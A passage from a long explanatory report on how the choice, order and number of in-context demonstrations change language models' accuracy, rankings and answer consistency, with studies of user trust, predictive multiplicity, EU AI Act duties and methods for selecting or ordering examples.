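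Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because Anvari always took the most likely token and processed one document at a time on a single machine. This rules out random sampling and variation in how a server batches requests. But some of the difference may come from field names. The prompt asked for all reasonable fields, and the scoring gave no credit for a correct value under a differently worded name. With middling sets, the share of fields that Qwen found under the expected name ranged from 62% to 69%. Some examples may have shown the expected names more clearly. Anvari did not report how many individual values changed between sets, and 47 forms are a small sample.

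One set failed with Qwen because its three complex forms took up so much of the prompt that part of the target form was cut off in all 47 cases. Anvari excluded that result from the average. In a product, the same mistake could look as if the model had suddenly become less capable.

### Which model looks better

Companies often choose a model by comparing several on the same prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues argued against this in *State of What Art?* (2024), after testing 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction. The choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Sclar and colleagues had found that changing only the prompt's layout could also reverse how models ranked.

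Anvari's results show that demonstrations can also reverse a ranking of models. The next table gives the percentage of fields for which each model returned exactly the right name and value.

| Demonstrations | Forms, Qwen2.5 | Forms, Llama 3 | Receipts, Qwen2.5 | Receipts, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4 | 30.3 | 68.7 | 38.7 |
| 1 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
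| 3 | 51.1 | 54.5 | 76.8 | 78.6 |

Without examples, Qwen led by 20 points on forms and 30 on receipts. With two or three examples, Llama led on both. A company that compared the models without examples and then added some to its product would have picked the weaker model for its purpose. On a second collection of receipts, with many more items, Qwen stayed ahead with and without examples, though its lead shrank from 13.5 points to 5.9.

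The example probably improved the format of Llama's answers more than its reading. On the first set of receipts, Llama found 65% of the fields without examples and 99.8% with one, even though the prompt already named the four fields. The distinction may not matter to a company that cares only about the final output, but it should matter to a researcher who wants to know which model reads documents better.

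The choice of examples matters as well as the number. If Qwen had its best middling set and Llama its worst, Qwen would score 6.5 points higher on Value F1. If Llama had its best and Qwen its worst, Llama would lead by 9.5 points. Anvari gave both models the same sets, so these figures are limits on what an uneven comparison could show, not reversals that Anvari observed.

### When the choice of examples decides a person's case

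A company that misranks its prompts loses some accuracy. Disagreement between equally accurate prompts matters more to the people whose cases are being decided. If a model screens applications, some applicants will pass under one prompt and fail under the other, and accuracy is no basis for choosing between the two.

The machine-learning literature calls this predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied it in ordinary classifiers in 2020 and proposed two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one of the equally good models, and discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction changes when one of those models replaces the one in use. For prompts of similar accuracy, ambiguity is a flip rate, and discrepancy is the disagreement between the current prompt and the one whose answers differ most from it.

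This isn't obviously unfair. Human clerks also disagree with each other, and any cut-off treats some nearly identical people differently. A fixed prompt at least gives every applicant the same examples. A product that retrieves examples for each query is harder to defend, because two applicants with almost the same record may get different ones. Scale also matters, because a prompt that handles every application will reject the same person each time, while someone turned down by one clerk may do better with another.

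A person may also get a different result without changing the prompt. In *Unstable Intelligence* (Rutgers Business Review), Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 business research articles was true or false, sending the same prompt ten times for each hypothesis. The study therefore measures run-to-run noise and cannot show any effect of demonstrations. They ran it on GPT-3.5 in 2024 and on GPT-5 mini, a small model, in 2025.

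| Result over ten identical prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong every time | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues stress that GPT-5 mini gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. It got about half of those wrong every time, which is a failure of accuracy, not consistency. The flip rate over all ten runs was 13.2%, but a user who asked only twice would see the answer change on between 3% and 7% of the hypotheses. This is because a hypothesis with one differing answer in ten has different answers in 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, and one with an even split has them in 25.

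GPT-5 mini's strong tendency to answer "true" probably kept the rate down. It was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original studies did not support. Its overall accuracy was 80%, which is possible only if the studies supported at least 76% of the hypotheses. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76% without ever changing its answer.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to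 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The article sets no limit on how many answers may change. Read literally, "consistently" refers to the level of accuracy, so a provider could argue that a system complies if it stays 85% accurate while changing its decision on a fifth of applicants. Those applicants have a better argument under the clause on inconsistencies. The duty to state accuracy is also a problem, because a figure measured with one demonstration set may not hold for the next.

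### What records of a live system cannot separate

Suppose the share of messages that the shop files under "technical" rises from 30% to 36% in the week after an employee edits the examples. The cause may be the edit, a faulty update to the shop's app, or a change the provider made to the model. The records contain only one answer per message, so they do not show what the model would have answered with the old examples. They also rarely contain the correct answer.

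It is also harder to tell whether examples caused an error when the system retrieves them. An unusual message is hard to classify and has few close matches in the store, so errors will tend to occur alongside poorly matched examples even if the examples did not cause them. Logging more messages would not show whether they did.

The shop could separate these causes by running saved messages through the old and new prompts on one version of the model, sending each prompt at least twice. This works only if the shop has kept the full text of every prompt, including any retrieved examples. If the provider has withdrawn the model version, the shop will not be able to tell why a particular customer got the answer they did, even with complete records.

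## Experiments on how users respond to inconsistent answers

A user can doubt a system and still act on its answers. Researchers therefore distinguish trust, the belief that a system is competent and dependable, from reliance, which means acting on its answers. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but turned to AI more often because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge their questions. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they illustrate how trust can fall without changing what people do.

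Lower trust can be useful, depending on which answers the user doubts. Reliance is appropriate when a user accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. In the earlier example of 100 messages, the first two prompts were 80% and 85% accurate. They produced the same answer for 83 messages, and that answer was right for 74 of them (89%). For the other 17, one of the two answers must be wrong.

Suppose an employee would sort 75% of the messages correctly without help, including 75% of those 17. If the employee doubts only the conflicting answers, accepting the rest and deciding those 17 messages alone, about 87 messages are sorted correctly. That is slightly better than the 85 from accepting every answer from the second prompt. If the employee comes to doubt every answer and ignores the system, the number falls to 75.

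### Conflicting answers side by side

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people react when they see an AI give conflicting answers. They asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person then read one, two or three short passages from an AI assistant. Every passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany, and gave supporting details.

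People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity lower than people whose passages agreed. The effect was small, with an estimated difference of 0.16 standard deviations in a regression (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). Lower accuracy cannot explain it, because 18 people read each possible combination of right and wrong passages, so on average half the passages were correct in both groups.

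Lee and colleagues also report that inconsistency improved comprehension, which they measured with three questions about the passages. The two groups' raw scores were similar, and an improvement of 0.13 standard deviations appeared only in a regression that controlled for other factors, such as the share of correct passages. In separate analyses, the improvement was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

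This is weaker evidence than the drop in ratings. One question asked for the main answer and counted only the United Kingdom as correct, so someone who had fully understood two passages about Germany would be marked wrong. The regression also could not fully separate conflict from accuracy, because a set of passages conflicted exactly when some but not all of them were correct. The participants' comments give the result some support, as several wrote that the differences had made them stop and reconsider what they were reading.

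The researchers measured reliance by counting how many people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer differed from it. When the passages conflicted, the researchers treated the answer that appeared in most of them as the AI's. The table combines the counts for each case.

| The AI's answer | All passages agreed | One of three disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 27 of 38 switched (71%) |
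| Wrong | 18 of 19 switched (95%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

A dissenting passage reduced people's reliance on the AI by about 25 percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. People became more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the groups were small. Some chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, and others chose the one that matched what they already believed.

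The design also made disagreement uninformative, because the majority was right just as often with a dissenting passage as without one. In a working system, conflicting answers are usually less likely to be right, as in the example of the 100 messages, so the same caution could be more useful there.

### Contradictions within one answer

Most products show one answer at a time, so users see a conflict only if the answer contradicts itself or they ask again. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, observed both as 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong on 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer on 9 of those. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, questioned it three more times and reached the right answer.

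The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants never learned which answers were correct. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but also population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. With no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time.

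The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and they affected only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment cannot show whether a contradiction would also lead people to reject right answers, which would make their reliance less appropriate.

A contradiction of this kind also lets the reader find the mistake, because anyone who divides 213 by 430 can see that the answer is wrong. If new demonstrations change a message's label from "technical" to "billing", the reader can't check the new label this way. Even when they could check, about seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer.

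### Repeated use with and without feedback

People who use a system repeatedly might learn from experience how much to rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them, usually by chatting with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for.

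In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth and last, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table gives the share of participants who then switched to the assistant's answer.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
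|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Experiments 1 and 2 ended with a question the participant had felt unsure about. Experiment 3 ended with one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, so everyone who switched answers had been misled. It also randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, which rules out the possibility that the first two experiments had different results only because they recruited different people.

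When people learned the correct answer after each question, they relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it. The gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so it is not evidence that people preferred the unhelpful assistant.

People without feedback resisted some of the false claims. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the assistant changed the minds of 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. But doubting particular claims did not lead people to doubt the assistant itself. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that an adviser is unreliable.

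People's stated trust in the assistant also did not match how much they relied on it. In Experiment 2, people rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) but followed the two equally often. In Experiment 1, people had seen the unhelpful assistant proved wrong four times in a row. They rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still switched to its last answer.

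The experiments varied the assistant's accuracy rather than its consistency. The unhelpful assistant was perfectly consistent because it was always wrong, and the mixed one was both less accurate and less predictable than the helpful one. The experiments are relevant to changing demonstrations mainly for what they show about feedback. Someone who asks each question once and never learns the correct answer may never notice that the system is unreliable, let alone that other examples would have changed its answer. A job applicant rejected by a screening system may not even see the system's answer.

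A good record can also make a later mistake more harmful. With feedback, the assistant that had been right four times misled 67% of people on the fifth question. Replacing a product's demonstrations after a long period of good results may create the same risk, since users will judge the new answers by the old record.

Users can start relying on AI before it has a good record. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 changed the minds of 83% of those who disagreed with it on the first question, compared with 50% for human advisers. A mixed record reduced reliance on GPT-5 more than on human advisers. On the last question, 55% of people followed GPT-5 after a mixed record and 90% after a helpful one. For human advisers, the figures were 45% and 51%, and the difference between them was not significant.

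Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may expect machines to behave more predictably than humans, and so infer more from a machine's past answers. Or the human advisers may have gained little from being right because they often explained the right answers badly. If the first explanation is correct, visible inconsistency should reduce reliance on an AI more than reliance on a person.

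Some products, like the shop's message sorter, return only a label. Experiment 3 included a similar case, in which the assistant gave an answer without reasons. With feedback, 25% of people followed the helpful assistant's last hint and 6% followed the unhelpful one's. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Bare answers were less persuasive than conversations, but people again needed feedback to tell the helpful assistant from the unhelpful one.

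These figures may not match everyday use. The first three experiments recruited students at one US university, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Each person interacted only five times, in one session, with an assistant instructed to defend an answer even if it was wrong. Months of ordinary use could give people more chances to discover mistakes, or make them rely on the system out of habit.

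### What users say they would do

Surveys can reach a broader group of users, but they record intentions. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 299 US users of language models, matched to the national population by age and sex. They asked about three rules for how a model should treat new information:

- It should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.
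- It should change its answer more when a claim brings it closer to the truth.
- It should keep a correct answer when it meets a conflicting claim.

The third rule comes closest to consistency, although it concerns resistance to false claims rather than to changes in the examples. For every rule, more than half of the respondents agreed with it and indicated that they would trust and use a model less if it broke the rule.

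These answers are good evidence that users care about such behaviour, but weak evidence that they would stop using an inconsistent system. The survey described each rule and gave an example, whereas a real user would first have to notice the problem. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested 13 models, including GPT-5, and found that they followed the first two rules only slightly better than chance, so many respondents were probably already using a model that broke those rules. The results for the unhelpful assistant in Experiment 1 show how far people's behaviour can differ from their stated intentions, even after they know about the mistakes.

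### The link to demonstrations

None of these studies changes the demonstrations behind a system and measures users' trust. The claim that such changes reduce trust is inferred from studies of conflicting passages, contradictory explanations and advisers with poor records. It is plausible when users can see that answers conflict, for example when two colleagues compare answers or a customer asks the same question before and after an update. When users can't see the conflict, a high flip rate may leave their trust unchanged even though the answers are less dependable.

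A direct test would give two groups of participants equally accurate assistants, one with fixed demonstrations and one with changing demonstrations. Participants would need to repeat some questions to see the inconsistency. Researchers would have to record both how people rated the assistant and whether they followed its answers, since the two can differ, and count accepted right answers separately from accepted wrong ones. Lee and colleagues come closest to this test because they kept average accuracy equal, but they tested a single question and showed the conflicting answers side by side.

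### Showing users more than one answer

Lee and colleagues recommend deliberately making inconsistency visible. They resampled their data to simulate models with accuracies from 50% to 98%. At every level, people who read two passages understood more than those who read one, while three passages generally reduced comprehension. People who read two or three passages also saw the AI as less capable. The researchers suspect that three passages took too much effort to compare, so people skimmed them and sided with the majority.

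The researchers advise developers to show one answer if a model is more than 90% accurate and two if it is less accurate. They chose the 90% threshold by judgement rather than deriving it from their results. In their simulation, the benefit of a second answer grew with accuracy, which would, if anything, favour showing two answers from the more accurate models as well. The simulation also uses data from only one question, about Nobel laureates, so it cannot show how well the advice would work for other tasks.

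Asking a model the same question again helps users catch a mistake only if the model sometimes changes its wrong answers. GPT-5 mini repeated many of its mistakes in all ten runs by Cicek and colleagues, so two matching answers can give false reassurance. Kim and colleagues saw some participants become more confident after ChatGPT repeated its answer.

Using different demonstrations for the second answer should reveal somewhat more disagreement than repeating the prompt, as it did in the portrait test. The user would then have to choose between the answers, unless the product compared them and withheld those that disagreed. Two conflicting labels may be useful to a shop employee who can reread the message, but a customer who wants to know whether a refund is due has much less information for choosing between two answers.

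Two answers also take longer to read, which may put off users who want a quick reply. Lee and colleagues suggest highlighting the differences so readers don't have to search for them.

Links to sources can help users check an answer without seeing a second answer. In the experiment with Theta, adding links to answers that had no explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The links therefore made reliance more appropriate, whereas the dissenting passage in the Nobel experiment reduced reliance on right and wrong answers alike. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. But the people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

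## Trials of choosing, ordering and adding demonstrations

If a model's answers depend too much on its demonstrations, a developer can try choosing better demonstrations, putting them in a better order or adding more. These methods change only the prompt, so they need no retraining, though some need labelled cases or the model's token probabilities.

A method makes a model less sensitive to its demonstrations only if it narrows the range of scores across prompts, and finding a good prompt does not do that. Suppose the 24 orders of four demonstrations score between 60% and 90%, and a search finds the one that scores 90%. If the developer keeps that order, users no longer see variation from ordering. But the model is still as sensitive to reordering as before, and a prompt with a fifth demonstration could again score anywhere in a wide range. Most trials measured accuracy and some measured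 its spread between prompts, but few measured flip rates.

### Retrieving examples similar to the query

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, tested a method that picks the stored examples closest in meaning to each query, as the products described earlier do. A separate model, called a sentence encoder, turns the texts into numbers so that the method can compare them. The nearest example comes first.

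The experiment compared retrieved examples with five random draws of the same size. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across draws.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 3 | 87.95 ± 2.74 | 91.99 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 64 | 28.6 ± 0.3 | 41.6 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 10 | 59.2 ± 0.4 | 62.4 |

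The gain depends on the encoder used to choose the examples. For the two sets of questions, Liu and colleagues used an encoder with extra training in comparing sentences. Examples chosen with a general encoder gave 57.5% on TriviaQA, slightly worse than random examples.

Some retrieved examples also contained the answer. For a question about which garden was the model for the Mughal Gardens in Delhi, the nearest example asked almost the same thing and gave the answer "The Persian style of architecture". In such cases, retrieval works partly as fact lookup. But copying the nearest example's answer scored only 24.0% on Natural Questions, so GPT-3 still contributed a good deal.

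Liu and colleagues describe the retrieval results as having no variance, but only because a given query always gets the same examples from the same store. This lack of variance does not show how GPT-3 would answer with another suitable set. When they tested five orders of the retrieved examples on Natural Questions, accuracy stayed between 41.6% and 42.8%.

Retrieval can raise accuracy and still treat similar cases differently, because each query gets its own demonstrations. Guo, Gao and colleagues provide some evidence of this for groups in *The Silent Amplifier*. They had models name the emotion in sentences about people whose names or pronouns indicated their gender. For each emotion, they compared how often a model recognised it for women and for men, then took the largest gap across emotions.

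| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, retrieved | Largest gap, random | Largest gap, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 84% | 92% | 15 points | 13 points |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 77% | 85% | 14 points | 19 points |
| OPT 6.7B | 81% | 84% | 18 points | 12 points |
| OPT 13B | 82% | 87% | 17 points | 21 points |

Retrieval improved accuracy in all four models but widened the gap in two. Accuracy also varied less when the researchers drew a different sample of training examples. The worst result for OPT 13B rose from 72% to 86%, a point below its average. The models are old, and group averages cannot show whether two people got different answers because they got different demonstrations.

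### Letting the model judge the examples

Choosing demonstrations by similarity doesn't account for which model will receive the prompt. In *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same random sets of demonstrations and found that the best set for one model was not the best for another. On SST-2, for example, the smaller Llama 2 did better with one set and the larger Llama 2 with another.

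Their method first retrieves 30 candidates by similarity, then ranks them by how well they help the model predict the text of the query:

H(x | c) = H(x, c) − H(c)

Here x is the query, c is a candidate choice of demonstrations, and H is the total surprisal of a text under the model, the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. Suppose H is 200 bits for one choice alone and 240 bits with the query added, so the query adds 40 bits. If H is 215 bits for another choice alone and 250 bits with the query, the query adds only 35 bits, so the method selects the second choice. The calculation does not use the query's correct label.

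With eight demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 71.2% on seven tasks with random examples, 76.1% with the most similar ones and 77.9% after the ranking. Similarity provided most of the gain. The ranking helped most on judging whether a sentence is subjective (80.4% to 85.8%) and whether a text answers a question (61.3% to 66.4%), but made no real difference on five-level film ratings. These figures are averages over three runs, so they do not show whether individual answers became steadier.

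The method also requires the model's probability for every word of the query, which GPT-6.2, for example, does not return.

### Examples with worked solutions

Retrieving the demonstrations most similar to the question can fail when demonstrations include reasoning. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested this method on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 128 demonstrations. On BANKING77, where the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories, the most similar demonstrations beat the least similar ones. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels, the most similar demonstrations did worse than the least similar ones or than demonstrations chosen without regard to similarity.

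A retrieved example can resemble a question but need a different method. One geometry problem asks for the length of part of the longest side of a right-angled triangle, which a solver can find by comparing areas or similar triangles. The example retrieved for it also has right-angled triangles and a diagram, but its solution relies on 60-degree angles, which make one side half the length of another.

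Chung and colleagues had more success when the demonstrations paired training problems with solutions sampled from the model itself, instead of the dataset's solutions. On number theory with 128 demonstrations, this raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 91.2% to 94.4%, averaged over five orderings of the demonstrations.

It also made one older model less sensitive to order. On geometry with 32 demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score rose from 22.2% to 35.9%, and the standard deviation across five orders fell from 8.1 points to 1.1, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen solutions with wrong final answers. The Qwen models were already fairly steady, and their spread did not fall consistently.

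Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily. This may be part of the reason, but Qwen3 8B did better with solutions from the stronger Qwen3 14B than with its own when it had 16 or 32 demonstrations. It did better with its own when it had 64 or 128.

### Choosing an order without labelled cases

Lu and colleagues had found that bad orders often made a model give nearly every case the same label. Their remedy looks for orders that avoid this, using only the demonstrations and the model:

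1. Write out every order of the demonstrations, 24 for a set of four.
2. Have the model continue each prompt, so that it invents new examples in the same format.
3. Pool the invented texts and discard their labels, which may be wrong.
4. Have the model classify all these texts under each order.
5. Calculate how evenly each order spreads its answers over the labels, and keep the four orders with the most even spread.

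Evenness is measured by entropy, −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ, where pᵥ is the share of texts that get label v. If the model labels 12 of 24 texts "positive" and 12 "negative" with one order of demonstrations, that order's entropy is 1 bit. If the model labels 22 of them positive with another order, that order's entropy is 0.41 bits, so it ranks lower.

The table compares all the tested orders with the four the method kept and the four that proved most accurate. Subj is a dataset of sentences to classify as subjective or objective.

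| Model and dataset | All orders | Highest entropy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, SST-2 | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 81.8 ± 3.9 | 86.1 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, Subj | 59.7 ± 10.4 | 70.9 ± 6.0 | 79.9 ± 5.7 |
| GPT-3 2.7B, SST-2 | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 80.2 ± 4.2 | 89.8 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-3 175B, SST-2 | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 94.7 ± 0.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, CB | 75.1 ± 5.1 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 83.0 ± 0.9 |

Across all models and tasks, accuracy rose by 13% relative to its starting value. The spread also fell in most cases, but mainly because the method threw out the worst orders, and the model's response to the 20 discarded orders did not change.

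The method sometimes lowered accuracy, for example by 3.1 points when the smallest GPT-2 classified questions by type, although Lu and colleagues call it a safe option. Entropy is also an imperfect guide, because a model that guesses at random scores high, and a good prompt scores low if most of the invented texts really belong to one category.

### Searching with labelled cases

A developer with labelled cases can measure the accuracy of each order directly. *Order Matters* tried up to 128 random orders of each demonstration set, scored them on a development set of up to 1,000 labelled cases, and tested the highest-scoring order on 500 other cases. It compared that order with whichever of the same orders did best on the test cases, which a developer could know only in hindsight.

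In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of that best order's accuracy. For written answers such as solutions to mathematics problems, trying 64 to 100 orders reached over 95%. Using more than about 250 development cases brought little further gain. Testing 16 orders on 250 cases takes 4,000 model calls, and testing 128 orders takes 32,000.

The search was often less useful than the percentages imply, because an average order already performed almost as well as the best one. The table gives percentage accuracies for some of the models. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

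| Model and dataset | Average order | Chosen order | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DBPedia | 32.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DBPedia | 77.4 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 7B, DBPedia | 84.7 | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 65.8 | 66.9 | 69.6 |

On GSM8K, Llama's chosen order reached 96% of the best order's accuracy, but an average order reached 95%. The search closed only 29% of the gap between the average and best orders. On DBPedia, Llama gained 31 points because many of its orders were very poor. The search therefore seems most worthwhile when a quick test of a few orders shows large differences. Some of the best order's lead is also luck, since the highest of 128 scores usually overstates that order's true accuracy.

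The best order of demonstrations did not carry over between GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Averaged over nine models, the best order from GSM8K scored 14.5% on MATH, compared with 14.8% for an average order and 18.8% for the best order found on MATH itself. The best order from MATH scored 40.0% on GSM8K, the same as an average order.

This failure is not surprising, because an order here is a fixed rearrangement of an alphabetical list, and the fifth example on one list is unrelated to the fifth on the other. The result is a reason not to reuse such rearrangements, but it does not show how well a particular prompt would work on new problems of the same kind.

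### Learning which orders tend to work

Random search for a good order becomes less effective as demonstrations are added. Four demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways, but 32 can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, so even thousands of tries cover almost none of them. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses the results of each round of tries to guide the next.

Their method gives every demonstration i a score θᵢ and fills the prompt one place at a time. The probability that demonstration i takes the next place is

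exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

where the sum covers the demonstrations not yet placed. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole order, known as the Plackett-Luce model. If exp(θ) is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, the order A, B, C has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or 0.38. The reverse order has a probability of 1/7 × 2/6, or 0.05.

All scores start equal. The method draws a batch of orders, measures their accuracy on labelled cases, and adjusts the scores to make the best fifth more likely. After several rounds it draws a final batch and keeps the order that does best on separate validation cases. A single set of scores cannot represent a rule such as "B should come second only if A comes first", so one version combines four sets.

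The next table gives average accuracy on five classification tasks. It uses the version of the Plackett-Luce method with four sets of scores, and the random search tried the same number of orders as that version.

| Model | Demonstrations | Original order | Random search | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 70.7 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
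| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 79.9 |

Random search provided most of the improvement in three of the four cases, and just under half of it in the fourth, Llama with 32 demonstrations. On three sets of mathematics problems with 32 demonstrations, Qwen averaged 40.9% with the Plackett-Luce method, compared with 38.4% with random search.

Batorski and Swoboda also tested the entropy criterion, which did little better than the original order on Llama and slightly worse on Qwen. But they describe it as favouring confident predictions, the opposite of Lu and colleagues' rule. If they ran it that way, the comparison is not a fair test of that rule.

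The search needs labelled data and a separate run for each task, and the researchers tried it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also does not make the model less sensitive to order. With a single set of scores, the search often ended up giving almost all the probability to one order.

### Adding more demonstrations

More demonstrations could make each one matter less. Chung and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which classification became less sensitive to the order of demonstrations as their number grew. They saw similarly low variation in their own classification tests.

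With worked solutions, they report the opposite. When they put the same demonstrations in five random orders, the standard deviation of accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations. They then repeated the test with newly drawn examples. The table gives the standard deviations in points. The last column is for 128 demonstrations in number theory and 90 in geometry.

| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
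|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that the repeat confirms the trend, but only Qwen2.5 14B shows a steady rise, and Qwen3 14B shows none. The standard deviations are also rough estimates because each comes from only five orders. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 1 point is compatible with a true value from 0.6 to 2.9 points. There is fairly good evidence that adding worked solutions does not reliably reduce order sensitivity, and weaker evidence that it increases it.

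Their explanation is that a model learns a method as it reads the solutions, so abrupt changes of topic disrupt it, and a long random sequence is more likely to contain such jumps. To measure the jumps, they turn each demonstration into a list of numbers eᵢ, treat it as a point in space, and calculate the turn at each point along the sequence:

θᵢ = arccos[ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (|eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁| |eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ|) ]

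The angle is 0 degrees if the path continues straight ahead and 180 degrees if it doubles back. On three kinds of mathematics problem with 128 demonstrations, orders with a larger average angle tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55.

This supports a link between smooth orders and accuracy, but doesn't fully explain why the spread in accuracy would grow with more demonstrations. In a longer random sequence, the total turning varies more between orders, but the average turn varies less. Since the correlation is based on the average, it would by itself imply a smaller spread. A larger spread would be easier to explain if a few very sharp jumps lastingly reduce accuracy, but the correlation is not a test of that.

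The researchers also used the idea to order demonstrations without any labelled development cases. Their program searches for a path through the demonstrations that keeps neighbours close together and avoids sharp turns. The search takes under a minute on an ordinary processor for up to 128 demonstrations. On OpenAI's GPT-5.2, this order beat the original one in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain was on geometry with 64 demonstrations, where the score rose from 75.4% to 80.8%. With 128 geometry demonstrations, the gain was only 0.2 points.

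Each comparison used only one original order, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. A second, more convincing test compared smooth orders with orders of the same demonstrations that kept neighbours close but turned sharply. The smooth orders were more accurate in all 16 comparisons on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 14B. The method selects a good order but does not show how much other orders would change the answers.

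Adding worked solutions does not always raise accuracy. Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% with 16 geometry demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, but Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length before answering, got worse at mathematics with more demonstrations. Worked solutions also take up a lot of space. A geometry demonstration can be about 30 times as long as one from BANKING77.

### Testing a tuned prompt again

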